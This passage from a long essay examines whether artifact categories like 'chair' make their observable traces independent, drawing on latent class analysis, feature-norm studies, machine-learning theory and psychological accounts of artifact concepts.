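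One fix is to improve the label, perhaps by having a second clerk check the first clerk's work. Another is to treat the label as a third trace and infer the true kind from all three. Latent class analysis, the method of Lazarsfeld and Henry, works this way. Berzofsky and Biemer state in *Weak Identifiability in Latent Class Analysis* that it needs at least three indicators, their term for traces. In the firm's records, any two of height, use and label agree 82% of the time. If all three have the same error rate, and it is below one half, that rate must be 10%. The analyst can therefore estimate the clerk's accuracy without having any piece known to be correctly labelled.

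But three traces of the dealer's chairs, each with a 10% exception rate, would agree at exactly the same rates. In both cases the analyst would find a hidden variable with two values, and could not tell from the rates alone whether it was the true kind behind a faulty label or a style within a correctly labelled kind. The analyst would need outside knowledge of furniture to tell whether the fault lay in the clerk's labelling or in the concept itself.

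### One trace that causes another

In an online shop, the person who writes the catalogue text may never see the chair and work only from its photograph. The graph then has an arrow between the traces themselves:

photograph → catalogue text

Suppose that poor lighting makes 10% of oak chairs look like walnut, and that the writer always describes the timber the photograph shows. Among oak chairs, the photograph and the text share about 0.469 bits of information, which is the whole uncertainty about whether the lighting was poor. Knowing the chair's kind, style, era and maker as well doesn't reduce this. If the writer had examined the chair itself and made independent mistakes, the photograph and the text would share no information once the timber was known.

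No fact about the chair can remove this dependence, because it arose after the chair was finished. A latent that included the lighting in the photograph could make the traces independent, but the concept of a chair would then have to include accidental details of its records.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate direct influence in *Natural Latents: The Concepts* with a grid of tiny magnets, each of which tends to line up with its neighbours. There is no natural latent when the observables are individual magnets, because neighbours affect each other directly. This local influence no longer matters when the observables are large chunks of the grid that are far enough apart. If the magnets interact strongly, the chunks are independent given the direction in which most of the magnets point, and any large chunk reveals this direction. Wentworth and Lorell add that closely related dogs may be correlated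 in ways that the general properties of dogs don't explain, and suggest that choosing suitable parts can avoid this too.

For the catalogue, the equivalent is to bundle the photograph and the text into a single observable and ask whether the kind mediates between that bundle and, say, how people use the chair. The photograph and the text are still correlated, but only within the bundle. This repair is reasonable if the two traces really are one piece of evidence in two forms. It also makes the test easier, since each bundle leaves fewer pairs to check, and an analyst who bundled every pair that stayed correlated could make any category pass.

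Some traces are correlated by definition, even though neither causes the other. The Stanford entry on Reichenbach's principle describes darts that land at random on a board with two marked regions, one inside the other. Every dart that hits the inner region also hits the outer one. Similarly, a chair can't have carved arms unless it has arms. If half of all chairs have arms and half of these arms are carved, then "has arms" and "has carved arms" have about 0.31 bits of mutual information. Recording the traces differently can remove this correlation, for example by describing the carving only for chairs with arms.

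### Local dependence in surveys

Survey researchers have the most practical experience with residual dependence, which they call local dependence. In *Local Dependence in Latent Class Analysis of Rare and Sensitive Events*, Berzofsky, Biemer and Kalsbeek (2014) name three sources: bivocality, latent heterogeneity and behaviourally correlated error.

Bivocality means that some of the questions measure a different latent variable from the others. In the United States National Inmate Survey, for example, three questions about sexual victimisation by other inmates covered both touching and sexual acts, while two covered only sexual acts. The answers to those two questions can be correlated even among inmates who have all experienced some form of victimisation, because both depend on whether the inmate experienced a sexual act. That is a hidden common cause, like the style that affects both the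 legs and the price of a chair.

Latent heterogeneity means that error rates differ between groups of people. Suppose that half of all furniture records come from museums, which get each entry wrong 1% of the time, and half from flea-market sellers, who get 30% wrong. The average error rate is 15.5%, so if errors were independent, two entries for the same object would both be wrong about 2.4% of the time. The actual rate is 4.5%. The hidden common cause here is a property of the record-keeper, so adding the object's style or maker to the latent variable may not capture it.

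Errors are behaviourally correlated when a mistake in one answer makes a mistake in another more likely. For example, someone who has already denied an event may deny it again to stay consistent. This corresponds to the catalogue text repeating the photograph's mistake about the timber.

The list has no counterpart to the outdoor shop's rule or the clerk's faulty label, probably because of how latent class analysis works. The method assumes that the class explains the answers, so the answers don't decide membership, and the analyst infers the class because no trustworthy label is available. People already use words for artifact categories, so both problems can arise there.

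Berzofsky, Edwards and Biemer, in *Classification Error in Measuring Sexual Victimization among Inmates*, applied a remedy for each source of dependence to the answers of 52,319 prison inmates. They in effect made the latent richer by adding a second latent variable for sexual acts and four variables that divided the inmates into groups, such as whether an inmate had trouble taking the survey. This accounted for some of the dependence, but four of the ten pairs of questions were still correlated, each made up of a broader question and a narrower one. The researchers dealt with these pairs by adding direct effects, terms that let one answer depend on another within a class. However, the leftover correlations could also have come from a further latent variable that nobody had thought of.

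The remedies depend on identifying which traces are still correlated within the category, and this can go badly wrong. *Local dependence LCA in R*, by the statistician Daniel Oberski, simulates four medical tests on 100 people. Two are good tests, which detect the disease in 80% of patients and give a false alarm in 10% of healthy people. The other two both record the same coin toss. A latent class analysis with two classes sorted the people by the coin toss, so the coin-toss tests looked perfect and the good tests looked almost worthless. When Oberski then checked which tests were still correlated within the classes, he found a correlation between the two good ones.

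A furniture catalogue whose text repeats what its photographs show has the same problem. An algorithm looking for two kinds of furniture might group the items by whether they look like oak or walnut, and then treat the difference between chairs and tables as residual dependence.

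## How much correlation is left inside real artifact categories?

Every figure for residual dependence so far has come from an invented shop. To get a real figure, a researcher has to record at least two traces of many objects of one kind and measure how much those traces still depend on each other. Mediation concerns this correlation within a single kind, such as chairs. Psychologists have correlated the features of everyday things since the 1980s, but most of them did so across kinds, such as chairs, lamps and hammers.

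### Measuring what remains

Suppose the dealer who sells country and modernist chairs examines 200 of them. Of these, 82 have turned legs and a low price, 82 have tubular legs and a high price, and each of the two mixed combinations has 18 chairs. The dealer can calculate the conditional mutual information directly from these counts, and it is again 0.320 bits.

Users of latent class analysis usually calculate a bivariate residual instead. For each combination of two traces, they take the difference between the observed number of objects and the number that independence within the classes would predict, square it and divide it by the predicted number. The residual is the sum of the results. Independence predicts 50 of the dealer's chairs for each of the four combinations, and each actual count differs from that by 32, so the residual is 4 × 32² / 50, or about 82. If the traces were independent,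 it would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty. This threshold is reliable for the dealer, who already knows that the objects are chairs, but an analyst who estimates the classes from the same data has to find the threshold by simulation.

With 2,000 chairs in the same proportions, the residual would be about 819, although the legs would predict the price no better than before. Oberski and Vermunt (2018), in *The Expected Parameter Change (EPC) for Local Dependence Assessment*, object that such residuals measure statistical significance when analysts need to know the size of the dependence. Large dependencies can seriously bias a latent class analysis, while small ones have little effect. Their alternative estimates how strong a direct link between two traces would be if the model allowed one. For the dealer's chairs, the odds of a high price are about 21 times as great with tubular legs as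 with turned ones, and this ratio doesn't grow with the sample size.

Oberski and Vermunt also show how many traces an analyst needs when the class is hidden. Three yes-or-no traces give seven independent proportions, and a model with two classes has seven unknowns, so the analyst has no data left to test for dependence. The house-clearance firm could estimate its clerk's error rate from three traces only by assuming that the traces are independent once the true kind is known. A fourth trace gives fifteen proportions against nine unknowns, enough to estimate the links between all six pairs.

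A researcher can also ask what share of the total correlation the category removes:

1 − TC(X | kind) / TC(X)

In the warehouse of hammers and chairs, shape and price share 1.5 bits overall and 0.5 bits given the kind, so knowing the kind removes two thirds of the correlation. That fraction depends on what else is in the warehouse. Suppose the stock is eight equally common kinds, and every kind except chairs has a single shape and a single price of its own. Shape and price then share 3.125 bits overall and 0.125 bits given the kind. The fraction removed rises to 96%, although whether a chair has arms still completely determines its price. The figure among chairs alone is therefore the better test of whether "chair" mediates the correlation.

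### What a sample can settle

Independent traces nearly always look slightly related in a sample. For two traces with r and c possible values, a sample of N objects shows on average about

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2)

bits of mutual information that isn't really there. For two yes-or-no traces and 20 chairs, this is 0.036 bits. With ten shapes and ten price bands, even 200 chairs would show about 0.29 bits, nearly as much as the dealer's two styles produce.

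Small samples also hide real dependence. If the legs and prices of the dealer's chairs each did not match the style in 30% of cases, a test at the 5% level would need about 150 chairs to have a 50% chance of detecting the correlation.

Shuffling deals with the first problem. The researcher randomly reassigns the prices among the chairs, recalculates the mutual information, and repeats this thousands of times. Each shuffle keeps every set of legs and every price but breaks any link between them, so the results show how much correlation chance alone would produce.

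This works because "chair" is a discrete label, which picks out a group of objects to shuffle. When the known variable is continuous, such as an exact date of manufacture, every chair may have a different value. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no general test can then be useful. If a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the true distribution, it also detects real dependence at most 5% of the time, and a larger sample doesn't help. Roughly speaking, the later decimal places of an exact date could encode the style of each chair. Legs and price would then be independent given the date, but no finite sample could distinguish this from ordinary dependence. The paper also shows that some of the undetectable cases are a fixed distance from every case of independence, so the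 problem isn't limited to faint correlations.

The theorem doesn't apply when the known variable has only a few values, because the researcher can test each group separately and combine the results. This covers the case where the variable is only the artifact's kind. If the variable also included an exact date, the theorem would apply, and the researcher would have to assume something about how traces change over time. Shah and Peters propose a test that predicts each trace from the known variable and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. If chairs grew wider and more expensive over two centuries for unrelated reasons, the test would find no correlation between the errors, provided that it predicted the average width and price for each date well enough.

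### Correlations across kinds

Most data on the features of everyday things comes from semantic feature norms, which are lists of the properties people write down for a word such as "chair". McRae, Seidenberg and de Sa (1997), in *On the Nature and Scope of Featural Representations of Word Meaning*, had 300 McGill University students list features of 76 living things and 114 artifacts, with 30 students describing each one. They kept a feature if at least five students had listed it for the same thing. To avoid spurious correlations, they then used only the 240 features shared by three or more things, and correlated each pair of features across all 190 things.

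At the 1% level, 1,190 pairs of features were correlated, or about 4% of all possible pairs. Most of these correlations were weak, and in 62% of the correlated pairs the two features shared less than a fifth of their variance. About 11% of pairs were correlated among the features of living things, compared with 6% among those of artifacts. On average, a living thing had 33.4 correlated pairs and an artifact had 13.9, although they had similar numbers of features (16.5 and 15.0).

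The averages for the ten categories were as follows.

| Category | Features per thing | Correlated pairs per thing |
|---|---|---|
| Fruits | 16 | 41 |
| Mammals | 19 | 38 |
| Birds | 15 | 33 |
| Weapons | 15 | 23 |
| Vegetables | 15 | 21 |
| Clothing | 16 | 19 |
| Vehicles | 15 | 14 |
| Kitchen items | 15 | 12 |
| Furniture | 15 | 8 |
| Tools | 14 | 7 |

Furniture and tools rank last, but these correlations are measured across kinds, so the ranking doesn't show whether traces are independent once we know that an object is a chair or a hammer. Fur and whiskers, for example, are correlated because tigers, dogs and lions have both, and someone who knows that an animal is a lion can already predict both features.

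Two features can be uncorrelated across kinds yet perfectly correlated within each kind. Suppose a shop sells equal numbers of dining chairs and garden chairs, and half of each have arms. The chairs with cushions are the dining chairs with arms and the garden chairs without arms. Arms and cushions are unrelated across the whole shop, but within either kind each determines the other, so the mediation error is one bit. McRae and colleagues acknowledge that their method would count such features as independent, though they doubt that any pair of natural categories has exactly this pattern.

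Barbara Malt and Edward Smith came closer to testing mediation in 1984. They too started from feature lists, but they calculated the correlations separately within each superordinate category, a broad category such as "furniture" or "bird". This holds a category fixed, but they compared kinds within it, as if one compared desks with wardrobes and sofas. Such a comparison can show whether "furniture" accounts for the features of its kinds, but not whether "chair" accounts for the features of individual chairs.

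Malt and Smith mainly wanted to know whether correlated features affect typicality, which is how good an example of its category people judge something to be. According to McRae and colleagues, adding the correlations to a standard measure of typicality improved its predictions slightly, but not significantly. This is weak evidence about the correlations, because features can occur together in the world without affecting typicality ratings.

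McRae and colleagues decided against calculating correlations within superordinate categories because they couldn't tell which categories to use. A knife, for example, could be a tool, a utensil, a kitchen item or a weapon. Antal and de Almeida (2026), in *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects*, also found disagreement about categories when they asked 100 people to name 260 line drawings and then the general category of each. The ordinary names had an average entropy of 0.55 bits per drawing, while the category names had 2.02 bits, with more disagreement about nonliving things than about living ones. A test of "tool" or "furniture" therefore relies on a label that people apply inconsistently, which can itself leave traces correlated.

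### An average close to chance

Garrard, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2001), in *Prototypicality, Distinctiveness, and Intercorrelation*, used a smaller and more controlled set of words. Twenty volunteers completed sentences that began with phrases such as "an owl is", "an owl has" and "an owl can". They analysed 30 living and 32 nonliving things, keeping the features that at least two volunteers had given, and correlated the features separately within each group. The average correlation was 0.13 for living things and 0.10 for nonliving things. With so few things in each group, a correlation had to reach about 0.35 to be significant, and about 90% of feature pairs fell short.

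The only category these figures hold fixed is "nonliving thing", which nobody would expect to explain much. The averages are also close to what chance would produce. If features were scattered at random over 32 things, the average squared correlation between two features would be 1/31, or about 0.032. The mean and standard deviation for nonliving things imply an average of about 0.039. For living things, chance would give 0.034, and the data give about 0.042. Most of the average squared correlation is therefore noise, and the difference between the two groups is tiny once we subtract it.

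A low average correlation between pairs of features is compatible with a large total correlation, so the average doesn't show that the features are nearly independent and can't replace a measurement of mediation error. When Garrard and colleagues ran a cluster analysis on the same lists, it grouped the things into land animals, birds, fruit and vehicles without any information about these categories. Features that belong to only one or two things make up a large part of such lists and lower the average.

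### Are artifact features closer to independent?

Both studies found less correlation among the features of artifacts than among those of natural kinds, and at least one psychological experiment fits this. *Correlated Properties in Artifact and Natural Kind Concepts* tested priming, in which a word speeds up the response to a related word shortly afterwards. The effect was predicted by the number of individual features two things shared if they were artifacts, and by the number of correlated pairs of features they shared if they were natural kinds. The paper attributes this difference to the higher proportion of correlated features in natural kinds. A defender of mediation could take this as a sign that people can think about artifacts using nearly independent features.

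However, much of the gap between living and nonliving things seems to come from features that most members of a category share. Garrard and colleagues found that living things have more of these features, such as having eyes, having ears, seeing and hearing. Anything with one of these features tends to have the others. Tools have no comparable set of shared features for people to list. But the correlations among animals' features don't show whether an artifact's features, such as a chair's legs and price, are independent.

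The results also depend on how researchers collect the features. When Antal and de Almeida showed people drawings and asked for three one-word features of each, living things averaged 16.7 shared features and nonliving things 17.2. They caution that the limit of three may have hidden a difference. They also compared their norms with three earlier sets on the 157 things that all four sets share. Distinctive features, meaning those that occur in only one or two things, averaged from 2.7 to 6.9 per thing, depending on the set. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (2025), which used large language models to help compile its norms, also reports remarkable differences from lists that people compiled alone.

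The most serious problem is that feature norms discard variation within a kind. If a volunteer wrote that an apple is red or green, Garrard and colleagues recorded "is red" and "is green" as two features of apples. McRae and colleagues did the same, and usually dropped words such as "generally" and "can be". A wholly red apple can't be wholly green, so the two colors are strongly dependent among actual apples, but the norms list both as features of an apple. The chair described by such a list, which "has arms" and "has castors", may not match any chair in a shop. People are also unlikely to mention a chair's maker, year or exact price, which are the traces most likely to be correlated within the kind.

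One finding concerns shape and use, two of the traces in question. Some researchers had predicted strong links between the form and function of artifacts, such as between being sharp and being used for cutting. Garrard and colleagues found that significant correlations were more common between two sensory features, or between two functional ones, than between a sensory feature and a functional one. This is mildly encouraging for mediation, but the correlations are again across artifact categories, not within one. Sharpness could be linked to cutting across artifacts but not among knives, where blade shape could still be linked to particular kinds of cutting.

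The lower figures for artifacts are therefore poor evidence that features are independent within a kind. They are better evidence about how redundant features are across a broad category such as tools. If the features of tools hardly cluster, it is hard to recognise something as a tool from one or two of them.

### A test that the data would allow

The Leuven Concept Data, which psychologists in Belgium published in 2008, avoids some of these problems. It covers 166 artifacts in six categories: clothing, kitchen utensils, musical instruments, tools, vehicles and weapons. Researchers collected long lists of features in Dutch, and four people then judged whether each artifact had each listed feature. A zero in the resulting table therefore means that the judges thought the feature was absent, whereas a zero in a feature norm may only mean that nobody mentioned it.

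*Detecting intra-categorical structure through contextual bundling on relevant attributes*, by Schneider, Tidke and colleagues, describes two such tables for artifacts. One has 301 features, such as "can be dangerous", that people produced for whole categories, and the other has 1,295 features, such as "works on electricity", that people produced for particular artifacts.

To test mediation, a researcher could take one category at a time, such as tools, and average the mutual information over every pair of features. Shuffling each feature among the tools and averaging again would estimate how much arises by chance, which is roughly 0.026 bits for two independent yes-or-no features in a category of about 28 artifacts. An average above the shuffled one would suggest that the features are still correlated within the category. Dividing this excess by the same excess for the whole table would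 show what fraction of the correlation the six categories fail to remove.

The number of significant pairs would be a much worse guide than the average over all pairs. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017) reports that the Leuven tables for single categories have about 20 to 30 members and 200 to 300 features. A table with 250 features has 31,125 pairs, so a test at the 5% level would flag about 1,500 of them even if all the features were independent. The average could reveal a dependence too weak to detect in any single pair, but the judges might have caused part of that dependence. For example, if they credited familiar tools with more features than unfamiliar ones, many features would be correlated for that reason alone.

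Nobody appears to have published this test. The nearest recent work, by Schneider and colleagues (August 2026), looks at structure within the Leuven categories. They approximated each table by a few overlapping blocks, each a set of objects that share a set of features, and tested whether the objects that fit their block best were also the ones people rate as most typical. With the features that people had produced for whole categories, this worked for animals but not for artifacts. Keeping only the most relevant features from the longer lists helped in some categories where the original method had failed, but failed in others where it had worked. These results show how well a model predicts typicality ratings, but they don't show how many bits the features of tools share.

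Even the missing test would only measure correlation within "tool" and "vehicle", because each row of the table is a kind, such as a hammer or a bus. Testing "chair" requires a table with one row per chair. The lists of actual chairs that Rosch and colleagues collected in 1976 were a start. Laboratory experiments can't fill the gap either. For example, *Category vs. Object Knowledge in Category-based Induction* (Murphy and Ross, 2010) reports seven experiments on whether people use correlations within a category to make predictions, but the categories were artificial, so the experimenters chose the correlations.

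The study would not need to be very large. With 400 chairs and ten yes-or-no traces recorded for each, chance would add less than 0.002 bits to each of the 45 pairs of traces. A residual dependence of 0.01 bits could therefore be measured with reasonable accuracy if it were typical of the pairs. It would be harder to find 400 chairs that represent chairs in general, rather than the stock of one shop or the survivors in a museum.

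### Anderson's argument from species

Without measurements, the case for independence has to rest on an argument about where categories come from. The psychologist John R. Anderson gave the best-known one in *The Adaptive Nature of Human Categorization* (1991). His rational model of categorization starts from the structure of the world and works out how an ideal learner would group the things in it. The learner judges how likely a thing with features f₁, …, fₙ is to belong to category k by the rule

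P(k | f₁, …, fₙ) ∝ P(k) · P(f₁ | k) · … · P(fₙ | k)

Multiplying the separate probabilities builds mediation into the model.

Anderson justified this by pointing to biological species. Members of one species generally can't breed with members of another, so species divide animals into groups that hardly overlap. Within a species, animals share a pool of genes and interbreed freely, so the features that vary are largely independent of each other. He argued that size and colour, for example, have little relation in a species whose members differ in both.

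Genetics supports the second step under certain conditions. If two genes are on different chromosomes and animals mate at random, the association between the genes halves every generation, so about a thousandth of it is left after ten. But one gene can affect several features, and a common cause can affect several parts of the body. Among red deer, large size and antlers go together because both depend on sex, and an animal with a long left leg nearly always has a long right one. Features can also stay associated in dog breeds, because breeders prevent random mating. So there is good reason to expect weak dependence between many pairs of features within a species, but not between all of them.

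Anderson thought that artifacts also fall into groups that hardly overlap, with exceptions such as mobile homes, which are both homes and vehicles. He suggested that the manufacturer's intended function could determine which group an object belongs to. However, Hampton et al., in *Feature Integration in Natural Language Concepts*, found that when people judged membership in contrasting categories, the artifact categories tended to overlap, while the biological ones tended to have gaps between them.

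Clear boundaries between kinds wouldn't make the features within a kind independent. Anderson expected independence because of interbreeding, which chairs don't do. A workshop can combine the legs of one chair with the back of another, which mixes features much as sexual reproduction does. But it can also repeat a whole design, which keeps the features together. Manufacture doesn't guarantee that associations between features will halve with each generation of chairs, so Anderson's argument doesn't apply to them without evidence about how makers work.

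The rational model's success in predicting how people categorise wouldn't supply this evidence, because the model can adjust its categories to fit the independence assumption. When features are correlated within a group, the model can often assign them a higher probability by splitting the group in two. Given the dealer's 200 chairs, it would have good reason to put country and modernist chairs in separate categories, within which legs and price are independent, even though English speakers call both kinds chairs.

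### The same assumption in machine learning

Computer scientists also assumed independence within categories, for a practical reason. In 1998 Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced co-training, a method for learning a category from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Their main example was a program that recognises the home pages of university courses. Each page has two traces: the words on the page and the words in links to it. The method trains a separate classifier on each trace, and uses the pages that each classifier labels most confidently to train the other.

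Blum and Mitchell's theory requires the category to satisfy both strong redundancy and mediation over the two traces. Mediation makes one classifier's mistakes random noise for the other. Suppose a classifier that uses only price labels the most expensive chairs as sculptures. If price and shape are independent among chairs, the mistakes are equally common among chairs of every shape, and a second classifier can learn to ignore them. But if the expensive chairs all have tubular legs, the second classifier will learn that chairs with tubular legs are sculptures.

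Co-training worked well in the original experiment, although real web pages were unlikely to meet the independence condition exactly. Starting from 12 labelled pages, it reduced the error rate from 11.1% to 5.0%. In 2004, Maria-Florina Balcan, Blum and Ke Yang replaced independence with a much weaker condition they called expansion, which requires that there are always enough examples that only one classifier is confident about, so that labels can keep spreading. In return, they assumed that neither classifier is ever wrong when it is confident.

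The theory of contrastive learning, a way of training image-recognition systems without labels, went through a similar change. In contrastive learning, the system learns to represent two altered versions of one photograph similarly, for example two crops with different colours, while keeping unrelated photographs apart. In an influential 2019 analysis, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues treated the two versions as independent draws from the same hidden category. Jeff HaoChen and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that this is unrealistic. Two crops of one photograph of a dog share far more than the fact that both show a dog.

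HaoChen and colleagues replaced the independence assumption with a condition on a graph. Each altered image is a point, and two points are connected if they could have come from the same photograph. The theory requires few connections between different categories, and enough within each category to keep it from splitting into many separate pieces. A plain dining chair and a padded armchair may have no crop in common, but a chain of intermediate chairs can connect them. If these conditions hold, a simple classifier can recover the categories from what the system has learned, however strongly the two crops of a photograph are correlated within a category.

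Both replacements show that a learner can find the category "chair" from unlabelled examples even if the category fails mediation. This removes one possible reason to assume mediation, that categories couldn't be learned without it. But neither replacement guarantees that one learner's concept can be translated into another's, because Wentworth and Lorell's theorems about translation require mediation.

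## Do designers' intentions tie traces together beyond the category?

Anderson suggested that a manufacturer's intended function could decide which kind an artifact belongs to. But a manufacturer always intends something more specific than "a chair". Suppose a school asks for stackable chairs. Each frame has to fit over the one below, the seat has to be light and easy to wipe, and the price has to suit a customer who needs three hundred. The manufacturer advertises the chair in catalogues for schools, and pupils sit on it in rows.

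The generic intention is to make a chair. The design brief is the particular intention behind a design, in this case to make a stacking chair for a school hall. Practically every chair's designer had the generic intention, so it can't produce a correlation among chairs. Only the brief could make mediation fail, because briefs vary and can therefore act as a hidden common cause, like style in the dealer's shop.

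A design brief can also affect many traces at once. Suppose half of a supplier's chairs are designed for halls and half for homes. Form, material, price, advertising and use each have two values, and each matches the brief in 90% of chairs, with independent exceptions. Any two of these traces share 0.320 bits given "chair", as legs and price did for the dealer. All five together have an entropy of 3.30 bits instead of the 5 bits that independence would give, so the conditional total correlation is 1.70 bits. It would be zero if the brief were also known.

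The dependence that a brief creates is limited. If the brief is the only thing connecting two traces, the information they share can't exceed the entropy of the brief, which is 1 bit for two equally common briefs and about 6.6 bits for a hundred. The brief also has no effect on traces that it leaves open. If a catalogue records ten traces and the brief influences five of them, it can correlate only 10 of the 45 pairs. Wentworth and Lorell's claim that "lots" of properties become independent could therefore still be true.

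Treating "stacking chair" as the real kind would reduce the remaining dependence between traces, but stacking chairs have different briefs too. A chair for a wedding marquee has to look good in photographs, which a school may not care about.

### Bloom's intentional-historical account

In 1996, the psychologist Paul Bloom made the generic intention central to artifact concepts. He began by arguing that neither shape nor use can define chairs. A beanbag chair and a deckchair have almost no shape in common. A broken chair is still a chair even if no one can use it, while a rock that hikers sit on isn't one.

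Bloom proposes that something belongs to an artifact kind if a person successfully created it with the intention that it belong to that kind. The word "successfully" excludes failed attempts, such as a heap of splintered wood produced by someone trying to make a chair.

This looks circular, since it explains what a chair is by the intention to make one. Bloom answers by adapting the philosopher Jerrold Levinson's theory of art. The maker intends the new object to be the same kind of thing as existing chairs, so the concept depends on a history of earlier objects as well as an intention.

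The last step explains how we recognise a chair even though we can't see its maker's intention. If an object's appearance and potential use are best explained by someone having meant to make a chair, we infer that intention and judge the object to be a chair. Shape and use are therefore good evidence that an object is a chair, although neither defines what a chair is.

Puebla-Ramírez and Chaigneau (2011), in *Is the Centrality of Design History Function an Effect of Causal Knowledge?*, give an example that fits this account. If someone uses an antique sewing machine cabinet as a table and a guest admires the table, the owner will probably reply that it is really a sewing machine cabinet. Psychologists have found this preference for original over current function in several kinds of experiment, with people of different ages and cultures.

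Bloom's account makes the category a cause of the traces. This avoids the outdoor shop's problem, because a seat doesn't become a chair by having enough of the right features. However, people have to infer the designer's intention from the features, so their labels will contain errors, and some correlation between the traces will remain among objects with the same label.

The account doesn't remove the correlation due to design briefs. The brief for the school chair implies that it is a chair, but the brief can't be inferred from the category alone. Kelemen and Carey (2007) make a stronger causal claim than the generic intention alone would allow. In their version of the "design stance", the function a designer intends determines an artifact's surface properties, the uses it can serve and its kind. The kind may contain all the relevant information if that function is simply "for sitting on",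 but it contains only a small part if the function is "for seating three hundred pupils in a hall that has to be empty by lunchtime".

### Physical form and conversation

In *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, Malt and Johnson (1989) questioned the older view that function is the core of an artifact concept. In experiments published in 1992, they described objects with a familiar function and a strange form. One, made and sold to carry people over water like a boat, was a rubber sphere pulled by a team of dolphins. People often refused to call such an object by the usual name, and often accepted that name for objects that had the usual form without the usual function.

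These results are strong evidence against defining a boat by its function, but weaker evidence against Bloom, because intending something to carry people over water isn't the same as intending it to be a boat. He can also say that a rubber sphere gives us little reason to think anyone was trying to make a boat.

If physical form directly helps decide membership, however, the category is partly an effect of its traces, as with "camping chair" in the outdoor shop. The resulting correlation between traces is probably small for "boat", because the usual features of boats cluster strongly.

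Barbara Malt and Steven Sloman raised a different objection in 2007. Bloom's reply, *More than words* (2007), describes their finding that the context of a conversation affects how people name artifacts. Malt and Sloman took this as evidence against Bloom's theory and for their own view that people choose names to suit their communicative goals. In the sewing machine example, the owner might well ask a helper to "put the lamp on the table", because the helper needs to find the right surface and doesn't need to know the cabinet's history.

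One defence of Bloom is that people can call something a table without thinking it is one. This separates the category from the word, which mediation has to do anyway, because the word is only one of the traces. If the choice of word varies with the conversation in a way unrelated to the object's other traces, it adds noise but no residual dependence. However, owners who use a cabinet as a table are more likely to call it one. The word and the use would then be correlated among sewing machine cabinets, even if Bloom is right about what they are.

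### HIPE as a causal graph

Sergio Chaigneau, Lawrence Barsalou and Steven Sloman proposed a theory of function in 2004 that gives intention a more limited role. They called it HIPE, for history, intention, physical environment and event sequence. History is what someone designed the object for, and intention is the goal of the person now using it. The physical environment includes the object's structure, and the event sequence includes the user's action and what results from it. The central causal graph is

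history → structure → outcome ← action ← goal

The designer's purpose affects the outcome only through the object's structure, and the user's goal affects it only through the user's action. If people think this way, structure and action should together screen off history and goal. To predict the outcome, someone who knows exactly how an object is built and what its user did with it shouldn't also need to know why it was made or what the user wanted.

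Chaigneau, Barsalou and Sloman tested this with stories about a mop, a pencil and a whistle. In the standard mop story, Jane makes an object for wiping up water by attaching a bundle of thick cloth to a four-foot stick. John later wants to wipe up a spill, finds the object and presses the cloth against the water. Each altered version made exactly one of the four causes unsuitable. For instance, the researchers changed the structure by replacing the cloth with plastic bags. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely the outcome was, whether the story illustrated the object's function, and whether the object's name was appropriate.

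Musker and Pavlick (2024), in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs*, reproduce the human results. The average ratings fell from those for the standard story by these amounts:

| Question | History changed | Goal changed | Action changed | Structure changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the outcome happen? | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Does the story show the function? | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
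| Is the name appropriate? | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

The results for the outcome and the function are close to HIPE's prediction. Changing the structure lowered the ratings by several points, while changing the history hardly affected them. The name depended mostly on structure. Musker and Pavlick find this reasonable, since flattening a bowl does more to stop it being a bowl than using it as a spoon does.

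Musker and Pavlick also point out that the screening was incomplete, because history and goal still had some effect. History affected the name about a quarter as much as structure did. One explanation consistent with HIPE is that the stories left out details. A reader who learns that nobody designed the object for wiping up water may suspect that its cloth isn't very absorbent. History would then change what the reader believes about the structure, and a full enough description would remove history's effect.

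Musker and Pavlick gave the same stories to language models. On the 1-to-7 scale, GPT-4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings, while GPT-3's followed HIPE less consistently. A system trained largely on text can therefore acquire much the same judgments, but the result is further evidence about beliefs and doesn't show how real mops vary.

Puebla-Ramírez and Chaigneau tested whether history matters only because of what it leads people to expect. They invented three artifacts, including a net of plant fibres that could either catch fish or carry stones. Thirty students each rated one artifact in 32 versions of its story, which covered every combination of suitable and unsuitable history, goal, action, structure and outcome. The question was always about the object's kind, for example whether it was a "fish-catcher".

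Goal and action had no significant effect. History, structure and outcome each did, and history's effect didn't differ significantly from either of the others. So the students gave weight to what the net was made for even though they knew from the story what it was like and whether it caught any fish. This result is hard to explain if people use history only to predict performance, but it fits Bloom's claim that the original intention is part of what makes something a member of its kind.

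The same experiment provides some indirect evidence about mediation. If people think a net's structure causes it to catch fish, a net full of holes that still catches fish should seem odder than the holes alone would make it, so the effects of structure and outcome should interact. Puebla-Ramírez and Chaigneau found no significant interactions between any of the factors. Under Anderson's rule, which multiplies a separate probability for each feature, each feature also counts for or against membership regardless of the others. The students therefore judged roughly as they would if they took the features to be independent given the kind. With thirty students and a seven-point scale, though, modest interactions could have gone undetected.

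### Which traces would become independent?

Even perfect screening in these experiments wouldn't show that a category mediates, because Chaigneau, Barsalou and Sloman held structure and action fixed, and both are traces. To test mediation, they would have had to hold only the category fixed.

In the HIPE graph, the outcome is independent of the design history and the user's goal once the structure and the action are known. But structure and outcome remain dependent even when everyone's intentions are known. Thick cloth absorbs more water than plastic bags do, whatever Jane was trying to make. Action and outcome also remain dependent, since waving a mop in the air doesn't dry the floor.

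The only path between structure and action in the graph runs through the outcome, which is a collider, so they are independent as long as the outcome is unknown. If people gave a name only to objects that worked, structure and action would be dependent among the objects with that name, just as the outdoor shop's rule made the features of camping chairs dependent. The students' judgments about the fish-catcher suggest that outcomes do influence such names.

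Traces outside the graph depend on history too. The brief for the school chair affects its frame and also the catalogue in which the maker advertises it:

frame ← brief → advertising

This path stays open even if an observer knows that the object is a chair and also knows the action and the outcome. To close it, the observer has to know the brief itself, or enough about the chair to reconstruct it.

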